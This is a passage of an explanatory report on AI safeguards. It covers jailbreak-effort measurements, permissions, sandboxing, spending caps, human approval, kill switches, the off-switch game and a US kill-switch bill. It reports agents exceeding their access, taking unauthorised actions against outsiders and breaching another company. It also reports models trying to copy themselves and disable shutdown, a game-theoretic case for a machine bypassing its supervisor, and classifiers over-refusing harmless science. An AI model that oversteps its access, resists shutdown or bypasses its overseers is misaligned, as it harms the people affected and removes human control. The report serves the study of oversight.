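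Anthropic also tried a safeguard that users couldn't see. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Within days Anthropic switched to visible fallbacks. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it explained that an invisible safeguard can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms than a visible one, which has to be robust because attackers can probe it, but it called its choice the wrong tradeoff. That judgment seems right, since users who don't know a safeguard has acted may rely on a deliberately weakened answer.

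### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". If missing a dangerous request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, then under Chow's rule the classifier should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, so nearly all the requests blocked near that threshold will be harmless.

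Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes the company as being "deliberately more conservative", with some legitimate science and security work going to Opus 4.8. At first, the classifier blocked almost all biology queries, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

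An overall refusal rate can hide how unevenly refusals affect users. A rate of 0.05% means one request in 2,000, which most people would rarely notice. But Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic, and the probe in the 2026 study flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A pharmacologist may therefore trigger the filter much more often than a novelist.

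In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Health questions and clinical work benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic continued to advise against using Fable for professional biology research.

With Fable 5.1, cybersecurity interventions per session in Anthropic's coding tool fell by about 60%. Part of the drop came from a policy change, as Anthropic now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. This change helps users, but it gives little evidence of whether the classifier has become better at telling good requests from bad ones.

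Mistakes can also cost users money. To discourage organised attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before any answer appears. It charges separately for the Opus answer, so our pharmacologist could pay twice for one reply from the weaker model. Vetted access to Mythos 5.1 would avoid much of this, but the programme has only just enrolled its first participants, and for now the model is available only to a set of US organisations.

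### How much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures safeguards by how long its experts need to defeat them. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly. For certain kinds of malicious request, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to defeat the safeguards of two models released six months apart. The institute still found vulnerabilities in the models with the strongest safeguards.

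In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks in about six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Its testers later found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent.

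Protection also varies within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team (testers who act as attackers), describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. The difference reflected where the developer had put its effort. The talk attributes improvements in safeguards to investment, not to more capable models.

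Safeguards vary just as much between developers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI describes testing four models under identical conditions in July 2026. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but FAR.AI broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. An attacker who doesn't need a particular model can choose the one with the weakest safeguards.

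The hours it takes to find a jailbreak are a helpful measure of progress, but they don't measure the effort needed to use one. Six hours of expert work is little for a criminal group, and if the group publishes the jailbreak, the next user may need only minutes. However, an outsider may lose several accounts while searching, and the developer may fix the flaw before anyone uses it on a large scale.

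A severity score can account for some of this. After the June suspension, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four things: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. The Amazon technique would score low on the first, since weaker models could do the same work. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a similar scale in November, based on the one security specialists use for software flaws. A shared scale would give governments a clearer basis for deciding when a flaw justifies taking a model away from everyone.

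### Models that anyone can download

Most of these layers work only because the developer runs the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run a copy. The developer then has no accounts to check or suspend and no conversations to review. A company that hosts the model for others can add its own classifiers, but someone running it privately can leave out or delete any classifiers.

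Trained refusals come with the weights, but a user who has a copy of the weights can train it further, which can weaken or remove the refusals. A probe is no harder to switch off, because it is separate code that reads the model's internal activations.

The developer of a downloadable model also loses the ability to repair a safeguard after release. In June, Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks and applied it to every Fable 5 user when access resumed. If someone finds a similar flaw in a downloadable model, its developer can publish a better version, but the old copies will keep working. A developer who wants lasting protection must therefore act before release, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or by not publishing the weights.

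Downloadable models also limit how much harm filters on other models can prevent. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, has downloadable weights. If such a model can do a task, blocking the request on Fable 5 mostly sends a determined attacker to another model. Filters prevent the most harm when the guarded model has a dangerous capability that no freely available model has.

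## Permissions, staged release and human approval

A filter can stop a harmful request only if it detects the harm. Harm is harder to detect when AI agents send emails, delete files and spend money, because many of their errors look like ordinary work. Other safeguards limit what an agent can access, how much it can spend or how many people a faulty version can affect. These limits work without detecting the error, whether it comes from a bug, an attacker or a bad decision by the model.

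### Least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that a program or person should have only the access the task requires. An agent that summarises invoices needs to read them but not pay them. Withholding the ability to pay removes the hazard, as with the dosing tool that has no connection to the infusion pump.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) limits a language model to a fixed list of actions when it responds to faults, such as a failed pump, in a simulated chemical plant. The model can change a controller's target within a fixed range, adjust the plant's throughput, start a standby pump, request a few operations such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. It can't move valves directly, retune controllers, or change or bypass the safety system. Any command outside the list fails automatically, so nobody has to judge whether it was sensible.

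General-purpose agents are harder to restrict, because nobody knows in advance what access a task will need. An agent may also seek more access than the task requires. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account.

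A permission can also be broader than it looks. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write rules that let certain commands run without approval. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written such a rule, and many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger, so a rule like this allows almost anything.

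### Isolation

Isolation, or sandboxing, means running an agent in a closed environment, such as a virtual machine with its own copy of the files and no network connection. If the agent deletes everything it can reach, the originals survive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

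A sandbox may protect its owner's systems without protecting anyone else. In its August 2026 *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents under test took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations over an internet connection that the testers had deliberately left open. Limiting an agent to a list of permitted addresses is a useful compromise, since an agent that only needs to download software has no reason to reach the rest of the internet. The sandbox boundary can also fail, as it did at OpenAI in July 2026, so it is safer to keep valuable passwords out of the sandbox.

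### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading firms had to limit fast, unsupervised software long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, made millions of unwanted trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains how this happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

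The fault was in a router, software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter this function used to detect when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight wrote new software that reused the switch that had turned on the old function, and a technician copied the software to only seven of the eight servers. When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old function, which kept sending orders to exchanges because it could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete. Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

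A cap on the size of each order would have caught very little, because the average trade was about 100 shares. Knight limited the prices of orders, but not of those that arrived before the market opened, as those 212 had. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no software stopped the router when the account exceeded it. Knight relied on people to watch a screen that didn't display the limits, gave no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened but couldn't quickly find its source.

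Knight ended with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, which grew by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. Stopping the router at the $2 million limit would have taken about a second and, at the same ratio of loss to position, reduced Knight's loss to around $140,000. This is a rough estimate, and a limit that low might also have interrupted legitimate trading, but even a limit a hundred times higher would have stopped the router within two minutes. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would also have exposed the problem.

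US law already required such controls. The SEC had adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, and requires controls reasonably designed to:

- reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a pre-set credit or capital limit, counting all orders together;
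- reject orders with an implausible price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates;
- let only authorised people use the trading systems;
- send reports of trades to surveillance staff immediately.

The broker must generally manage these controls itself, review them every year and have its chief executive certify them. The rule does not say how high the limits should be. SEC staff guidance from 2014 leaves the amount to the broker's "reasonable business judgment", according to a legal note published by Mondaq. Brokers differ too much in size for one figure to suit them all, but a broker could set a limit so high that it would never stop anything.

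Knight's reviewers had concluded that the firm complied with the rule. They listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The year before, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks accidentally traded on test data. It fixed that system without asking whether others could also send bad orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC said was the first case brought under the rule.

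### Limits on an agent that buys things

The same limits apply to an agent that spends a company's money. Suppose an agent pays for office supplies from an account that holds $100,000. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, a fault makes it place an order every minute, each as large as its limits allow. The table shows the most the company can lose if someone stops the agent after an hour, or if no one stops it until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours after the fault begins. Each daily limit resets at midnight.

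| Limits in force | Stopped after 1 hour | Stopped on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $200 per purchase | $12,000 | $100,000 |
| $200 per purchase and $1,000 per day | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Both caps, with payment 24 hours after each order | $0 | $3,000 |
| Both caps, with payment 72 hours after each order | $0 | $0 |

The cap on each purchase only slows the loss. At $200 a minute, the account is empty after 8 hours and 20 minutes, so by Monday the company has lost as much as it would have with no cap. The daily cap limits the loss to $1,000 for each of the four calendar days the fault lasts into. With a 24-hour delay, the company can still cancel every order placed after 9 a.m. on Sunday. But the agent can spend Sunday's whole allowance in the first few minutes after midnight, so the delay saves only Monday's $1,000. A 72-hour delay prevents the whole loss because it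 is longer than the weekend.

These figures depend on some details of how the company sets the limits:

- The caps have to count orders as soon as the agent places them. If the daily cap counts only completed payments, it registers nothing during a 24-hour delay, and the agent can order $288,000 of supplies before the first payment goes through. Knight made a similar mistake, since its position limits ignored outstanding orders.
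- The limit has to cover all copies of the agent together. Ten copies with separate $1,000 caps can spend $10,000 a day, which is why the market access rule counts a broker's orders in total.
- The agent must not be able to change the caps.
- A delay helps only if someone looks at the orders in time and the seller accepts cancellations.

Caps also delay legitimate work. An employee who needs a $300 chair has to ask someone to approve it, and if this happens often, the company will probably raise the cap. A cap just above normal spending interrupts people least, but the company needs records of that spending to set it.

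Money is only one measure of harm. For a hospital, ordering $20 of the wrong drug may be worse than ordering $1,000 of unwanted paper. Designers can cap other quantities, such as the number of files an agent deletes in an hour or the number of strangers it emails. A cap on emails would still let a single disastrous one through, but it would keep the agent from sending it to every customer.

### Rollback and staged release

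If an agent's action is reversible, people can correct it afterward. Programmers use version control, which keeps earlier copies of their files, and Claude Code can usually edit files inside a project without approval, partly because the user can review the changes later. But version control restores only what someone has saved to it. One common command discards all work that hasn't been saved there, so Anthropic now automatically checks the state of the files before letting such a command run. Nobody can take back a sent email or a leaked password, but a delay before sending, like the delay before payment, gives people time to cancel.

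Restoring an earlier version of the software can make things worse. While the faulty server was sending orders, Knight's staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Those servers still had the old function, so they began sending orders in the same way. Rollback is safe only if the earlier version still works under current conditions, and the best way to find out is to test it before anyone needs it. Rollback also does not undo actions the software has already taken, so Knight would still have owned the shares.

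Staged release limits how many people a faulty version can reach. The developer first gives an update to a small share of users, compares the results with those of the old version, and then expands in steps. Suppose an update causes serious damage in 1 task out of 10,000, and users run 100,000 tasks a day. If everyone gets the update at once, it causes serious damage about ten times on the first day. If only 1% of users get it, it causes serious damage about once every ten days.

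The fault also takes longer to appear in the small group. At 1,000 tasks a day, a one-day trial has about a 90% chance of missing it, and the developer would need 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Short stages are therefore useful mainly for catching common faults.

Before a release begins, developers should decide what will make them stop it and give someone the authority to do so. Once it is under way, it is tempting to explain away bad results. Developers could, for example, stop after any irreversible loss, or if users undo the agent's changes twice as often as before. The SEC found that Knight's technical staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

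Some faults don't appear in the early stages of a release, including those that depend on its size. Knight had installed its software in stages over several days, but the trading programme that used it opened only on 1 August, so the earlier stages apparently didn't test anything important. Waymo's requests for human confirmation worked well with a few cars but failed when a power cut affected hundreds.

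### A gate for industrial advice

Spending caps don't help much when a harmful action has no obvious price. Opening a valve costs nothing, but it may ruin a batch of chemicals or release a dangerous gas. An alternative is to check each proposed action before anyone carries it out.

Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, designed such a gate for language models that advise the operators of industrial plants. They argue that testing whether a model correctly diagnoses a fault is not enough. A model may recognise that a reactor is losing its cooling and still recommend something that breaks a procedure or relies on a faulty sensor. The model therefore has to submit a structured record of its proposed action, which software checks in five steps:

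1. The record is complete and valid.
2. The evidence it cites exists, is up to date and fits the state of the plant.
3. It addresses the relevant hazard.
4. The model has the authority to propose this action, and the procedure allows it.
5. The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

The gate rejects the record if it fails any step, regardless of its results on the others. The plant operator also chooses whether the model may only advise, may propose actions for a person to approve, or may act by itself within fixed limits. Waiting, checking a measurement and passing the problem to a person are all valid answers. In one test case, passing the problem to a person is the only right answer, because the model has no authority to act.

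Vyas and Mercangöz tested these gates in *OperAItor*. Their version does not accept the model's own diagnosis as evidence, only measurements and other trusted records. For the last step, it simulates the next 30 minutes and calculates how close the plant would come to each safety limit. For an upper limit:

margin = (limit − predicted value) / (limit − normal value)

If the normal pressure is 3 bar and the limit is 4 bar, a predicted pressure of 3.5 bar leaves a margin of 0.5. The gate rejects any action that would cross a limit or reduce the smallest margin by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing. If the pressure would reach 3.5 bar without any action, the gate would reject an action that raised it to 3.75 bar, because the margin would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

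The researchers ran 20 scenarios with one or more faults and counted how often the plant stopped.

| Set-up | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
| No agent | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, unchecked | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with a second call to the same model as judge | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with rule-based gates | 7 |
| GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, with some form of check | 5 to 8 |

The Llama rows give the clearest evidence for the gates, because the last row also reflects the use of better models. Results were worse with the judge than with no check. The judge may have missed the same problems as the model it was judging, and each time it rejected a good action, the fault continued. After four rejected proposals, the system takes no new action. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so part of the difference between 13 and 7 could be chance. In four scenarios, none of the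 single commands they tried could have kept the plant running.

In nearly all of these scenarios, a stop means the plant's independent safety system correctly shut it down. The experiment therefore shows that gates can prevent costly shutdowns, but provides little evidence about whether they prevent accidents. The researchers also paused the simulated plant while the models and gates worked, which is impossible with a real plant. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a similar system that addresses this problem by handing control to the safety system if no safe plan emerges in time.

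The gates check actions against procedures and limits that engineers write, so a gate will pass an action that follows a wrong procedure.

### Human approval and its failure rate

Many systems leave the final decision to a person, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But a person who approves an agent's actions is also a kind of monitor and can miss problems. Researchers can measure how often this happens.

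Anthropic tested human approval in 2026 with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check that Anthropic was evaluating blocked 89% of them. The share that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

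Using both safeguards together would have stopped only slightly more commands than the automatic check alone. The automatic check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught just 6 of these, so the combination would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89%. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The testers apparently had trouble with the same commands as the software.

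These figures call for caution because Anthropic was testing its own product, which it then made the default for many users. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. In an earlier test, the automatic check did worse on a smaller set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, missing 17% of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems. Even so, the gap is so large that routine approval is clearly a weak safeguard for this kind of work.

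In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that, of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than others, so awareness of the risk doesn't seem to be enough to ensure close review. The sample came from LinkedIn and a paid survey platform, and may not represent developers in general.

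Time is part of the explanation. A developer who spends 20 seconds on each of 200 daily requests loses more than an hour a day. If 1 command in 10,000 is dangerous, the developer sees a dangerous one about every 50 working days and gets almost no practice in recognising them. In faster systems, people have no time to approve anything. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute while its staff looked for the cause.

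Many requests also don't give the reviewer enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect clear (some cases involved both). For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

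Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, adds to these problems. It can affect even someone who sees only one suggestion a day. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one but were more likely to believe it was secure. Misra and colleagues warn that a model's stated confidence can make the bias worse, because people may follow a confident wrong answer and ignore a hesitant right one.

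Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of the rejected plans are probably unwanted rather than dangerous, but the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully than individual requests. It therefore makes sense to ask for approval rarely, at points where the decision matters, and to describe the effect of an action ("this deletes 4,000 customer records") rather than the command itself. An employer can also insert harmless test requests, as Anthropic did, to learn how often its reviewers notice a bad request.

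Approval also can't replace a spending cap. Suppose the purchasing agent places ten fraudulent orders of $500 and a manager has to approve each one. If the manager catches 13.6% of them, the expected loss falls from $5,000 to $4,320, but the company can still lose the full $5,000. A daily cap of $1,000 limits each day's loss to that amount, even if the manager approves every order.

An approval step holds the order until someone agrees, whereas a delay before payment lets it go through unless someone objects. A delay is reasonable for a box of paper, but not for a transfer of the company's savings.

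## Alarms and emergency shutdown

Spending caps and approval steps limit what an agent can do, but if a system is already causing damage, someone or something has to stop it. Emergency shutdown, which politicians often call a kill switch, is the ability to halt or restrict a running AI system quickly. Chemical plants have had an equivalent for decades, and it works without a human decision.

A plant's emergency shutdown system has a sensor, a logic unit and a valve. The sensor measures, for example, the pressure in a reactor. The logic unit, a simple computer, compares the reading with a fixed limit. If the pressure passes the limit, the unit closes the valve on the feed pipe without waiting for an operator. Engineers keep this equipment separate from the computers that normally run the plant, so that a fault in those computers can't disable it. In many designs, compressed air holds the valve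 open against a spring. If the air supply fails, the spring closes the valve, on the same principle as Westinghouse's train brake.

Plants usually also have an alarm that sounds at a lower limit. Suppose the normal pressure is 10 bar, the alarm sounds at 12, the valve closes at 14 and the reactor may burst at 20. If the pressure rises by 0.2 bar a minute, the operator has ten minutes after the alarm to fix the problem and avoid a costly stop. If it rises by 4 bar a minute, the operator has 30 seconds, which is probably too little time to find the cause. The valve still closes well before the pressure reaches 20 bar.

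A shutdown valve may stay open for years, and if it rusts in place, nobody notices during normal operation. Engineers therefore test it at set intervals. If they test it yearly, a valve that sticks at a random time stays stuck for six months on average before anyone finds out, compared with about two weeks if they test it monthly. A full test interrupts production, so plants sometimes move the valve only partway. This shows the valve isn't stuck, but not that it would close completely.

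### Where someone can switch off an AI system

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several levels at which someone could intervene in an AI system, from the chips and buildings to the software and networks. Each level has an "intervention owner", whoever has the technical control to carry out a shutdown, and the action can be narrow or broad. The network and hardware actions in the table are examples from the paper, and the first row adds what a company can do to a model it runs itself.

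| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Suspend one account | Stop the model for all users | Company running the model |
| Network | Block one internet address | Cut connections between many addresses | Network operators |
| Hardware | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole data centre | Data centre operator |

A developer may not control the switch it needs in an emergency. If it rents its computers, it can stop its own software, but it needs the provider's help to cut the power.

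Different incidents also call for different switches. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model through an ordinary account, blocking that person's access may be enough. If an agent has escaped from a closed environment without its operator's knowledge, stopping it may take several broader actions by different organisations. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that whoever orders a shutdown will need to know:

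- where the incident is coming from;
- which action, or combination of actions, would stop it with the least disruption;
- who controls that action, and how to reach them;
- how to check that it worked.

Engineers at a chemical plant answer these questions before the plant opens. In an AI incident, people may have to answer the first one while the damage continues, but they can work out much of the rest beforehand. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Scientific American that companies without the right policies in advance "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work (Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*).

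Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local switch is "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable, but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. He thinks local action could have been enough for the incidents so far. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June supports his point about local switches, since the company withdrew a model it hosted from all its users.

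Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, described a more ambitious design to Hall. Each chip in a data centre would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. This is the closest AI equivalent of the spring-loaded valve, because a broken connection shuts the chip down.

But the design does badly on the earlier question of whether a state remains safe if every copy of a system enters it at once. A fault in the transmitter would stop every chip within a minute, including those running hospital software. An attacker who could block the message could do the same, and one who could forge it could keep a dangerous system running. Smaller groups of chips with separate transmitters would limit the damage from one fault but give attackers more transmitters to target.

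### Alarms that nobody has to act on

An alarm is a fail-safe only if someone must act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI staff received a warning in June 2026 about suspicious activity by agents in a test and let the test continue, weeks before the company's models breached another company's systems.

A timer can strengthen an alarm by stopping the system if nobody responds within, say, ten minutes. This protects against a missed alarm, but not against a wrong response. A stricter rule stops the system as soon as the alarm sounds and keeps it off until staff have explained the warning.

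The stricter rule especially suits tests, because usually no customer depends on them. Suppose pausing a test for a day costs $20,000 and would prevent $20 million of damage if an agent were really breaking out. The pause is then worthwhile whenever the alarm has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. If pausing a product with millions of users cost $10 million and would prevent the same damage, that chance would have to exceed 50%. Developers could therefore reasonably use automatic stops during testing and rely more on human decisions after release, although those decisions must still be quick.

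An automatic stop also needs a trigger as easy to measure as pressure, and "dangerous behaviour" is too vague. If the testers have isolated an agent, clear triggers include any connection from it to an outside address and any use of a password that nobody gave it. A simple program could detect these and stop the test without having to understand what the agent was trying to do, though it would miss harm done through permitted channels.

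Fixed rules for shutdown matter partly because people have reasons not to shut a system down. Vermeer told Hall that companies' incentives are "not aligned" with using a kill switch, even one that is trivial to build, because a shutdown costs them money and may put them behind competitors. As with a staged release, the company should decide beforehand what will trigger a shutdown, so that an employee on call at night doesn't have to weigh those losses against an unclear warning.

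### The off-switch game

Unlike a reactor, an AI agent might deliberately interfere with its own shutdown mechanism. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable the kill switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) uses a simple mathematical model to determine when a machine would have reason to leave its off switch alone.

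In the game, a machine is considering an action. It tries to do what is best for a human, but isn't sure whether this action is good or bad for that person. It has three choices:

- act immediately;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the machine thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. The human knows which is true, and so allows the action only if it is good. The expected values are:

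- act immediately: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1
- switch off: 0
- propose and wait: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is better by 6, which is exactly the expected loss that the human prevents (0.3 × 20). The machine therefore has a reason to keep its switch working, even though nobody has ordered it to. In general, if U is the action's value to the human and E stands for the expected value, the gain from waiting is:

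E[the larger of U and 0] − the larger of E[U] and 0

This can't be negative as long as the human knows U and chooses correctly, because the human then gets the better outcome in every case.

The gain shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. The last column of the table allows for human error and shows how often the human can be wrong, about good and bad actions alike, before waiting becomes worse than acting.

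| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, perfect human | Gain from waiting | Highest human error rate at which waiting is still better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | None |

In the first row, if the human is wrong with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e. The human wrongly blocks a good action with probability 0.7e, which loses 10, and wrongly allows a bad one with probability 0.3e, which loses 20. At e = 0.5, waiting is worth 0.5, and the machine does better by acting. A machine that is 99% sure has a reason to bypass anyone who is wrong more than 2% of the time. A machine that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, so even a small loss from delay gives it a reason to act.

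A human who keeps stopping good actions gives this machine a reason to resist the switch, while one who carelessly approves bad actions makes the switch nearly useless but gives the machine little reason to resist it. Let c be the share of bad actions that the human stops, and f the share of good actions that the human stops by mistake. In the first row, the gain from waiting, compared with acting, is 6c − 7f. If the human approves everything, c and f are both 0, so waiting gains nothing. The testers in Anthropic's study of human approval stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. With c = 0.136, the gain is positive as long as the human wrongly blocks fewer than about 12% of good actions.

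Bypassing a poor supervisor is the right choice by the machine's own estimates, but those estimates may be wrong. If the machine is certain that an action is worth +10 when the true value is −20, it acts and the human loses 20. The machine is also least likely to wait for the human's decision when it is most confident, so the human can't correct the mistake.

The game also assumes that the machine is trying to benefit the human. A machine trained to pursue something else, such as a high score on a test, can't score once it is off, so it may have a reason to avoid shutdown. The result suggests that designers should keep a system uncertain about what people want and willing to treat their objections as information, but it doesn't show that any existing model will accept being switched off. A switch that the system can't reach is safer, for the same reason that a plant keeps its shutdown equipment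 separate. For an AI agent, that means running the switch on other computers, with passwords that the agent can't obtain.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on emergency shutdown, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July 2026. At the time, nothing required developers of powerful models to keep a working ability to intervene, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 90 days after enactment to write rules.

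A system would be covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company would be covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Covered companies would have to be able to:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
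- shut the system down.

DHS would also have to consider requiring graduated measures that match the severity and urgency of the risk. A company might slow the system down, limit its computing power, disable one of its capabilities, or suspend or shut down the whole system. It might also move the work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. DHS would have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. According to the sponsors' announcement, the bill would establish a graduated framework, but the text would only require DHS to consider one.

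DHS could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- its unintended behaviour causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

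Only the third kind requires actual harm, so DHS could sometimes act before anyone is hurt. It would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and it could order only proportionate action. The company would then preserve the model's weights and records, tell its users as far as practical, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would check this, for example through an audit or inspection.

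A company that violated the law could face fines of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in revenue from the model would lose all of it in 25 days. The largest developers earn far more, so the same fine would affect them less.

The bill describes the shutdown capability in detail, which is the equivalent of the valve in a chemical plant's shutdown system. It gives much less detail on detecting an incident and deciding whether to shut down, which are the jobs of the plant's sensor and logic unit. DHS would learn of an incident mainly from the company, which would have 15 days to report it, and officials would then decide what to do. This process is far too slow for an agent that can do its damage in an afternoon. The bill also doesn't require regular tests of the shutdown capability. DHS could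 perhaps require them by rule, and a company could run a partial test by shutting down a small share of its servers, much as a plant tests a valve by moving it partway.

The exclusion of testing is a more serious gap. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill covers companies only for systems they offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach behind the bill began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems that this incident caused. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so an incident may no longer count as part of a test once the agent leaves that environment, but the bill still wouldn't cover an unreleased model. Explicitly covering internal tests would fix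 this, and shutting down a system during a test also disrupts the fewest people.

On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair that month, wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before a new Congress begins in January. Otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it.

### The Senate bill and California's order

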